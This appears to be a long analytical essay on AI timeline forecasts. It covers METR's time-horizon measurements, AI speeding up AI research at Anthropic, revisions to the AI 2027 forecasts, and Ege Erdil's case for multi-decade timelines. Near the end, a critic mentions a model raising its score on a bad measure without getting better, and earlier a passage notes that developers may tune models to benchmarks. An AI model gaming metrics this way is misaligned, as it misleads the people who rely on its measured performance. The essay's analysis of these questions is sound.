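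Because the horizon grows exponentially, choosing a much longer target task delays the projected date relatively little. A forty-year career is forty times as long as a working year, but it adds only about three years even at the slow rate. For AI to reach the working-year target in 2050, the doubling time would have to average about 31 months from now on, more than four times the long-run figure. People who hold the default view therefore can't defend it just by choosing a longer task. They have to expect the trend to slow drastically or argue that success on these tasks is weak evidence of human-level ability.

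### Which horizon counts as human-level?

Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because of an argument by Richard Ngo. He wrote that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people who have a month for the same task would be better than humans at writing large applications, founding start-ups and making scientific discoveries. New employees also start to be useful after about a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a job as people do. But Ngo meant every kind of month-long task, and completing half, or even 80 percent, of month-long software tasks is much easier. Kwa and colleagues say their forecast isn't a forecast of AGI.

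There may be no finite horizon that equals human-level ability. People can work on a project for decades, and an AGI that matched them at every length would have an infinite horizon. Comparing the AI's success rate with people's may make more sense. In the original study, the professionals succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks, so a 50 percent success rate is close to theirs.

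*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum post, compares AI with humans by finding the task length at which their success curves cross. This gives Claude Opus 4.5 the absurd horizon in the title, about 844,000 years. But the human curve is based on METR's contractors, who didn't have strong incentives to succeed. If well-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the same model's horizon drops to 36 minutes, though the estimated date for human-level performance only moves from early to late 2026. Even if that estimate was right, matching contractors on self-contained software tasks is too low a bar for AGI, since late 2026 has come without it.

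The contractors were also new to the code. On some of METR's own internal programming tasks, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the software's maintainers, and the AI's results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. At those ratios, a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes corresponds to about 10 to 37 minutes of work by someone who knows the project.

### Do software tasks represent other work?

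Most jobs involve other people, changing circumstances and results that a computer can't score. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the AI is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at similar rates on both.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other activities, including self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface, though often with weaker data. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

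If the gap between AI's time horizons on software and on other work stays constant, it delays the arrival date by a fixed amount. For a job where the horizon is a hundred times shorter than on software, AI needs 6.6 more doublings to catch up to its current software horizon, which take about 27 months at the fast rate and 47 at the slow one. A gap that keeps growing is a much better argument for a late date.

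Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and on real work is growing. He used data that OpenAI and Google published about AI's performance on their internal work. For the same models, benchmarks implied 80 percent horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He puts OpenAI's internal horizon at about 12 minutes and finds that it grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict.

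The size of the gap is uncertain. Naam didn't have METR measurements for these models, so he estimated them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Some real requests may also be impossible to complete. If 15 percent are, an AI has to succeed at 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall, and with the invented curve above, it can do that only on tasks one-fifth as long. The slower growth is harder to dismiss. Four months is a short time, but if the internal figures keep growing slowly for another year or two, the dates in the table will look far too early for real work.

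A plausible reason for such a difference is that companies have improved models' coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, the practice-and-reward stage of training. This works well when a computer can check the answer, and less well when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told reporters he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

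### How reliable are the measurements?

The tasks that matter most for measuring current models are the scarcest. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and the original set had only 14 tasks in that range. The larger set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

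That is why the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is so uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who worked at METR by the time she wrote it, had expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. In March she already thought that forecast was too low, but she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. When a model solves nearly everything in the set, a few long tasks determine where its curve crosses 50 percent. Small choices in the analysis also matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20 percent but changed earlier ones less.

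These errors affect a forecast less than their size suggests. The whole interval from 5.3 to 66 hours covers 3.6 doublings, so it shifts the date by about 15 months at the fast rate and 25 at the slow one. An error in the doubling time would shift the date more, but the doubling time is better established, because a set of tasks that is too easy or too hard shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction and so distorts their growth rate less.

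*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests the trend by treating METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave harder tasks to better programmers, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

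Even if the doubling time is accurate, AI ability may not be rising steadily. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly each time task length doubles. They found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

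GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so some of the growth since 2023 came from crossing this easy stretch. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential, and it didn't slow down after models passed 30 minutes. But their result makes it riskier to extrapolate to year-long tasks, because nobody has measured how much harder those are for AI than week-long ones. The forecast dates would move earlier if the difference is small and later if it is large.

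### Is there a good reason to extrapolate?

Critics object that no theory explains why task length should keep doubling. METR considered its May measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours, and a working year is 125 times longer than that. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people for sharing the graph as if it showed that AI may soon replace much of the world's knowledge work. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main developers, partly agrees. In a January note for METR (2026), he wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support.

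These are good reasons for wide error bars, but they don't favour late dates over early ones. Someone who expects the trend to stop should be able to say what will stop it and roughly when. Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. Growth could always level off, but while it shows no sign of slowing, we can't tell from the data where the ceiling is.

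Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the default view some support from seventy years without AGI, can also be applied to the trend in task length. The rise from 2 seconds to 12 hours took about 14 doublings. If each doubling that arrives roughly on schedule counts as a success, the chance that the next 9.3 also do is 15/(15 + 9.3), or about 62 percent. For the 5.75 doublings to a working month, it is 72 percent. These numbers are crude because the doublings aren't really independent trials. But anyone who trusts the rule when it counts against AGI should accept it here too, unless they have a specific reason to think the trend will change.

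The most important reason to expect a slowdown is that growth in computing power will probably slow from about 2028, which could delay month-long tasks by several years, as Whitfill and colleagues projected. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* also forecasts that the recent tenfold growth a year will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. Companies can increase that share quickly while it is small, but it can't exceed the whole budget. Going back to a seven-month doubling time would delay year-long tasks by a little over two years. The post's median forecast for AGI was still about three years away.

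The trend could also speed up. A person who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one, so each doubling may become easier as AI gets better at planning and at correcting its own mistakes. AI can also help build its successors, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that AI may already have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic.

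## Does AI that speeds up AI research make past rates a poor guide?

Projections of computing power and of the length of tasks AI can complete extend growth rates from years when people did nearly all AI research. If AI now does a good part of that research, progress should be faster than projected, and the better AI that results can do even more of the research. This feedback is the main reason some forecasters expect AI to match the best human researchers within about a year.

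Even a one-time speed-up in AI research could bring human-level AI sooner. Work that would take twelve years at the old pace takes six at twice that pace. But forecasts that it will arrive as early as 2027 mostly depend on the pace continuing to rise.

### When does the feedback sustain itself?

Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. When they find a better algorithm, the same chips can run more AI researchers, or better ones. But researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. Progress speeds up if the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the research, and slows down if it doesn't.

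The usual test is how much software efficiency (what developers get out of a given amount of computing) improves each time the total research done so far doubles. If efficiency also doubles, the next doubling requires twice as much research, but the same computing can now run twice as many AI researchers, so it takes as long as the last one. Progress slows if efficiency improves by less than this, and can accelerate only if it improves by more.

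Suppose the research workforce doubles each time efficiency doubles. If each doubling of research yields two doublings of efficiency, each new doubling of efficiency needs only about 1.4 times as much research as the last, so it takes about 70 percent as long. If a doubling of research yields only half a doubling of efficiency, each new doubling of efficiency needs four times as much research as the last and takes twice as long.

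| Doubling of efficiency | AI workforce at the start | Time taken, high return (2 doublings) | Time taken, low return (½ doubling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 2 | 4.2 months | 1 year |
| Third | 4 | 3 months | 2 years |
| Fourth | 8 | 2.1 months | 4 years |
| Fifth | 16 | 1.5 months | 8 years |
| All five | | 17 months | 15½ years |

With the high return, efficiency becomes infinite under the formula before the end of the second year. That can't happen, so some other limit would have to stop the growth. With the low return, the feedback fades, although the first couple of doublings still come quickly.

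The feedback is also weaker while people do part of the work. If AI did half of a research project instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, the project would finish only twice as fast.

### Experiments need computing power

The main objection to the feedback argument is that AI researchers have to train models to see whether an idea works, and that takes chips. A company can multiply its AI workforce by improving its software, but it can't build data centres nearly as fast.

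Economists often model this by treating labour and computing power as inputs to research. If the two matter equally, research output grows with the square root of each, so doubling the workforce without adding chips raises output only 1.4-fold. In the high-return case above, the research needed for each doubling of efficiency also grows 1.4-fold, so progress no longer accelerates and every doubling takes six months. With equal weighting, progress accelerates only if a doubling of research yields more than two doublings of efficiency.

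The objection is even stronger if labour can't replace computing power beyond some point, because extra researchers would then just wait for experiments to finish. But good researchers waste less computing power by choosing better experiments, and better algorithms reduce the computing power that some experiments need.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks it plausible that computing power caps the speed-up, but at several times today's pace. He adds that some of the best algorithms may show their advantage only in very large training runs, so researchers with a fixed stock of chips might never find them.

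### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The best-known forecast based on this feedback is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding in early 2027, then speeds up research so much that superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. He and other team members expected the events later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s.

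In December 2025 the group released the AI Futures Model, which gave later dates, mainly because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. Since then the forecasts have moved earlier three times. The first two revisions changed the date for the Automated Coder, the group's milestone for automating software engineering.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
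|---|---|---|
| With the December 2025 model | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April revision came mainly from METR's time horizons. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 percent horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

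By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wanted a method that didn't depend on guessing the right horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up an AI company's programmers. They assumed that the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, and the doubling time at five months. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

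Nobody knows the current uplift precisely. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that it rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, while a METR study of developers measured between 1.04 and 1.2. METR (2026) considers its result a probable lower bound, because 30 to 50 percent of the developers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. With the other two numbers unchanged, starting from 1.04 gives spring 2030 and starting from 4 gives September 2027. Even this large disagreement about the current uplift moves the date by less than three years. The doubling time therefore matters more, and the evidence for it comes from a few surveys of enthusiastic staff.

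The group's third method used AI companies' combined revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so growth in the total could speed up just because Anthropic made up a larger share of it.

The group found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, but it remained very uncertain. Lifland's August forecast gave the Automated Coder a 10 percent chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance of arriving after October 2070, even if companies went as fast as they technically could.

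### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The November revision was much larger, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

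The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Before October 2025, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on it. Since then they have gained about 29 a year, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR estimated the ratio of the new rate to the old at 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising.

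The scores of unreleased models are an important part of the case that AI progress is accelerating. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says these scores rule out a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no change in pace before or after it. He says someone looking only at public models could see that pattern.

AI progress can speed up without AI being the cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method can speed up progress once without starting a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration at Anthropic, and thought that factors other than AI probably contributed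 in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI.

The 80 percent figure is the weakest number in the argument, and much of what follows depends on it. METR called it substantially uncertain, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

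Still, METR had little reason to exaggerate, and its result deserves somewhat more trust because its staff hadn't expected to find much acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who models AI progress, had also expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Anthropic's own statements had been more cautious. In the public version of an August document, it said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing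 on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration, but it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

METR's finding comes from only one company, Anthropic, and the acceleration fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. If the earlier scores were too low, part of Anthropic's acceleration isn't real. Most of the tests also have clear answers, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that nobody knows how well the result applies to messier work.

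### From twice the pace to 2027

Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. A simple calculation gives the same number. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the extra is 0.9. Eighty percent of that is 0.72, so with AI's contribution alone the pace would be 1.72 times the old one. The result changes a good deal within METR's own range:

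| Total acceleration | AI's part, if it caused 80% of the extra | AI's part, if it caused half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 (Anthropic's index) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 2.6 | 2 |

An acceleration of 1.7 times in November 2026 is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. Progress had been behind the story in February, when Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put it at about 65 percent of the story's pace in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. A critic quoted on Second Thoughts pointed out that the speed-up from AI was then only 17 percent of what the story had predicted.

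The group then used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive. In the table, "research taste" means skill at choosing which experiments to run.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
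| Extend the growth in how much speed-up each index point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the labour speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Davidson's simple model of the feedback | Some time in 2027, if software feedback can sustain itself |
| AI Futures Model, restricted to simulations that match METR's figure | February 2027 |

All the group's forecasters concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed the work. In August, Kokotajlo had given it even odds of arriving before 2029. Lifland's forecast moved more, since his August median for the easier Automated Coder milestone was 2030. The group's 35 to 65 percent chance of arrival before 2028 is for a different milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which covers cognitive work in general.

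The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use Anthropic's figures for the past year or so. If its benchmark scores or its staff's reports exaggerate the acceleration, several of the dates are too early. The first two methods and the fourth are also biased towards late dates, because they don't allow for AI speeding up progress any further.

The last method uses the AI Futures Model, which runs many simulations with different assumptions, such as how much computing power limits research. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4 percent chance that the speed-up would reach 1.7 times by November. The group kept only the simulations in which it did and looked at when SAR arrived. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later, because the simulations that matched only the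 November figure usually had faster growth.

Such a surprise can mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. Suppose someone trusts the model's 4 percent and, to use invented numbers, thinks METR would report a result like this 80 percent of the time if the acceleration really were that large and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. They should then put the chance that the acceleration is real at about 25 percent. To accept METR's figure as the group did, a person must either think METR is very unlikely to be wrong or already have doubts about the model. Such doubts were reasonable, since so many of the model's assumptions were guesses.

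But the group kept relying on the model that had just failed. It looked into why the model failed but couldn't reach strong conclusions. This matters little for SAR, because the simple extrapolations give similar dates without the model. But those extrapolations can't forecast much beyond SAR, so the TED-AI forecast depends more heavily on a model whose mistake nobody has identified.

### How much faster are the researchers?

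To check METR's estimate, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from a doubling of overall progress to how much AI would have to help individual researchers. Part of that progress comes from larger training runs, which METR says didn't speed up, so algorithms would have to improve more than twice as fast as before, by her estimate 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, researchers' output has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Researchers would also use up the easy ideas faster, so she thought the speed-up needed after several months might be about 10 times.

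A tenfold speed-up in labour would be as if everyone at Anthropic experienced ten days for every day that passed outside. It would be worth much more than hiring ten times as many people, who would have to divide the work among themselves and coordinate it. In the calculation, this speed-up only doubles the pace of progress, which shows how much computing power already limits research.

Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times in October 2026, which agrees surprisingly well. But the figure comes from informal polls in which they reacted with emoji to messages on the company's chat system, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that its own past research had found people's answers to such questions poorly calibrated.

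Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely accepted METR's findings and then changed his mind. He calculated that, under the assumptions of a model by Greenblatt, even a 7-fold speed-up would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers, or 91 percent of its computing power for experiments, than give up its best AI. He doubted that its researchers would agree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* expressed similar doubts about an earlier claim of a 4-fold speed-up, if the claim meant that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times faster.

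OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power or staff they would give up to keep the newest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful. The median answer was 30 percent of the computing power or 40 percent of the staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times for each researcher and 1.10 to 1.12 times for overall progress. These figures understate the total speed-up from AI because they leave out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed.

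An estimate based on Anthropic's code output falls between these extremes. The company said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) tried several standard economic models and found that all of them implied coding agents alone sped up each researcher more than twofold, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

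Tadepalli's best argument is that METR publicly ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, so Anthropic probably did. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the usual amount of experiment compute makes progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI. Multiplying that by 1.12 for AI's help gives about 1.4, which matches METR's figure for all developers but is well below the 1.9 for Anthropic. Tadepalli himself thinks AI's help sped up progress by a factor of more than 1.12.

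If extra chips caused half the acceleration, that half will last only while Anthropic can keep buying chips faster than before, but growth in computing power will probably slow from about 2028.

### Has the revision gone too far?

Tadepalli also objects to extrapolating from AI research to all other work. METR measured progress at one kind of work, much of which a computer can check. Even if AI takes over AI research in 2027, it may need data from hospitals, factories or courtrooms to beat the experts there, and collecting that data can take years. METR's report gives someone who already believed in such an obstacle no reason to change their mind. On this view, SAR could arrive in 2027 and TED-AI much later.

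He also points out that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 models had largely caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's by November. Many people, including him, had expected those two companies to pull away because they had better internal models to help with their research. Google's progress would be hard to explain if AI assistance were now deciding which company leads. It is only moderate evidence against that, because Anthropic's unreleased models may still be well ahead, and Google can make up for weaker assistance with other advantages, such as its supply of chips.

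Others accept most of METR's findings but not the forecast. Mowshowitz puts SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He would still be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028 if nobody slows the work down. He also thinks many people who changed their forecasts in November should have changed them months earlier, since the companies had been describing the same acceleration all along.

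Davidson thinks METR's report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research but weaker evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. He divides the feedback loop into three links. The first, from better AI to more research labour, looks much stronger than he had thought, because about two years' worth of progress on the index produced a very large increase in labour. He changed his mind only slightly about the second, from more labour to more total research effort, where the shortage of computing power matters. The third, from research effort to better AI, looks a bit stronger than he had thought.

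Anthropic's pace roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. This is evidence against the most extreme form of the compute objection, in which extra labour hardly helps, but it can't test the moderate form, in which computing power caps progress at, say, five times the old pace. A company going twice as fast wouldn't have reached that cap, and its figures could look much the same as if there were no cap. Davidson considers such a cap plausible and thinks the feedback could still go either way.

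## Why do some informed forecasters still expect it to take decades?

Some forecasters know this evidence well and still expect a long wait. One of the most detailed arguments is *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) by Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI and now at Google DeepMind. He estimated a median of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, and a 30 percent chance that it happens within ten. He wrote that people in AI often treated timelines of 1 to 10 years as the "default position", so he accepted the burden of arguing against it and didn't claim that late dates were the default.

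### Which trend should forecasters extend?

In Erdil's view, people who expect AGI within a few years are mostly extending a trend in how impressive AI seems. But nobody knows how impressive a system has to be before it can do most remote jobs, so they can't get a date from that trend. He preferred to extend the trend in revenue, and chose Nvidia's because the company, the leading maker of AI chips, publishes accounts every quarter and sells to most of the industry.

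Erdil used wages to estimate how much revenue full automation would bring. Workers receive about 60 percent of American national income, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46 percent of wages, or roughly $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because most countries have fewer such jobs. Customers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2024, so revenue would have to double between seven and eight times to reach that level. At its recent growth rate, that would take 7 or 8 years.

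Erdil didn't expect that rate to last. Internet companies' revenue doubled about once a year in the 1990s, but it has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation. Nvidia's revenue had grown in roughly a straight line since early 2023, and at that pace it would take centuries to reach $20 trillion. He settled on a path in between, with growth slowing by about 30 percent at each doubling. The table assumes that seven doublings remain and that the first takes a year.

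| Slowdown in growth at each doubling | Time for all seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 years |
| 15% | 12 years |
| 25% | 19 years |
| 30% | 26 years |
| 50% (close to a straight line) | 127 years |

Erdil's argument for multi-decade timelines needs growth to slow by about a quarter or more at each doubling. He wrote that the exact figure didn't matter because any slowdown would lead to timelines that long, but a 15 percent slowdown gives only 12 years. AI companies' combined revenue has since done the opposite of slowing, growing faster in 2025 and early 2026 than in 2024.

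The $20 trillion target also assumes that AI will cost as much as the workers it replaces. If it did the same work for a tenth of the price, customers would pay $2 trillion, only a little over four doublings from the 2024 figure. Revenue also measures the AI work customers already pay for, so it could stay far below the target for years after somebody builds AGI. Part of Erdil's 20 years is therefore diffusion, the time it takes people to put a technology to use.

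### His doubts about a software explosion

Revenue could still take off if AI sped up its own development. Erdil doubts that AI can do this on a fixed stock of chips, partly because experiments need computing power. He also thinks a researcher's job involves many messy details besides writing code and interpreting results, so automating it shouldn't be much easier than automating remote work in general. Like Davidson, he suspects that many of the best software improvements work only at large scale.

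He admitted that these arguments were "not very strong" and thought that if they were wrong, a software explosion was about as likely as not. Overall, he gave a 10 percent chance that within a decade, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled.

Erdil finds explosive economic growth plausible, but he expects it to come from AI working across the whole economy, including in chip factories and data collection. That feedback starts only after AI has automated much of the economy, so it can't make full automation arrive much sooner.

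METR's assessment of Anthropic counts against the claim about researchers' jobs. By October 2026, AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's research a good deal, but the best models still failed most ordinary freelance projects. So AI research looks easier to speed up than remote work in general, though Anthropic hasn't fully automated it either.

### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s Hans Moravec and other roboticists noticed that some tasks people find difficult, such as playing draughts, were easy for computers, while some that people find easy, such as seeing and walking as well as a small child, were very hard. This is called Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that evolution has refined perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and people aren't very good at it. It is therefore much easier to build a machine that beats people at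 algebra than one that matches them at seeing.

Erdil applied this to cost and speed. He estimated that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at jobs with many steps, such as those OpenAI's Deep Research does. As AI takes on work that human brains do well, he expects its advantage to shrink until AI is no cheaper or faster than a person.

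In that case, automating all remote work would take an enormous number of chips. Erdil thought the natural time to expect it was when the world's AI chips could match the computation of all human brains combined. If each brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁴. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips performed about 4 × 10²¹, equivalent to four million brains. Erdil calculated that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year could pay for 10²⁶ operations a second, more than ten times humanity's total.

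The date when companies' total computing power matches humanity's depends heavily on how quickly they add chips. If that power grew 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as sales of AI chips have grown, the date would be early 2033. If the estimate of the brain's computing power were off by a factor of ten, the date would shift by about two and a half years.

A chip shortage limits how much work AI does more than which tasks it can do. A system could meet the expert panel's definition of AGI even if there were only enough chips to run a few million copies. Moravec's paradox would delay AGI itself only if ordinary jobs took so much computation that AI couldn't do them within the panel's cost limit, or if AI couldn't do some of them at any price.

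### Erdil's debate with Kokotajlo

Erdil's forecasts have moved earlier too. In a dialogue with Cotra and Kokotajlo in November 2023, his median forecast for AI able to do 99 percent of fully remote jobs was 40 years away, or around 2063. Cotra's was 13 years away and Kokotajlo's was 4. In a later Epoch AI podcast, *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil said that each forecast differed from the next by a factor of about three.

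In April 2025, Erdil forecast full automation of remote work around 2045. By the time of Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a podcast with Erdil and Kokotajlo released in late November, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. These milestones aren't identical, but his date has moved more than twenty years earlier in three years.

Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on more than Patel had expected. They disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at about 20 percent and Kokotajlo put it above 50. Going from 20 to 50 percent multiplies the odds by four, so fairly modest evidence could settle the disagreement.

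Erdil's estimate of the chance of a software explosion has risen sharply. His earlier estimate was 10 percent per decade, or about 3 percent over three years if spread evenly. In the debate he gave 10 to 20 percent for the next three years, though he still thought the evidence didn't justify going higher. Kokotajlo repeated his forecast that AI would probably take over AI research in 2027, and he expected weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly after that.

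Erdil's forecast is hard to describe as "decades away" because his median is 14 years away. He also gives superhuman AI about the same chance of arriving before 2029 as LEAP's experts give their own version of AGI by 2039.

For 2027, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence. Erdil expected AI to gain two abilities that sceptics often say it lacks: beating any video game on Steam, the main online shop for computer games, and controlling robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed.

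### Learning from little, and on the job

Critics who point to missing abilities have to show that AI lacks something a skilled worker needs, and also that researchers will take decades to develop it. The first is usually easier. According to the forum post *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett differed mainly over whether agency, the ability to pursue goals independently, is fundamentally harder for AI than specialised skill. Such doubts may be one reason most researchers in the AAAI survey didn't expect scaling alone to produce AGI.

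People learn from far less material than AI does. Someone who heard or read 50,000 words a day for twenty years would take in about 365 million words. Under the Chinchilla rule, a training run the size of Grok 4's would use roughly a hundred thousand times as much text. People also keep learning on the job, while a model's parameters normally stay fixed once it is in use. The model can consult notes, but it doesn't improve over six months as a new employee does.

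Dwarkesh Patel has argued for about a year and a half that such gaps make AI much less useful than it looks. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't be his video editor. Yet he expects superintelligence by 2030. Computers can check many results in AI research, as in mathematics, so AI can become good at this research without being good at most jobs. AI that is better at research could then find the missing learning methods, which would help with every other kind of work.

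One critic answered that most of the work is deciding what to measure, because a model can raise its score on a bad measure without getting better. Patel suggested several measures that are harder to cheat, including how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, and whether an AI trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also pointed out that researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it proved useful for much else.

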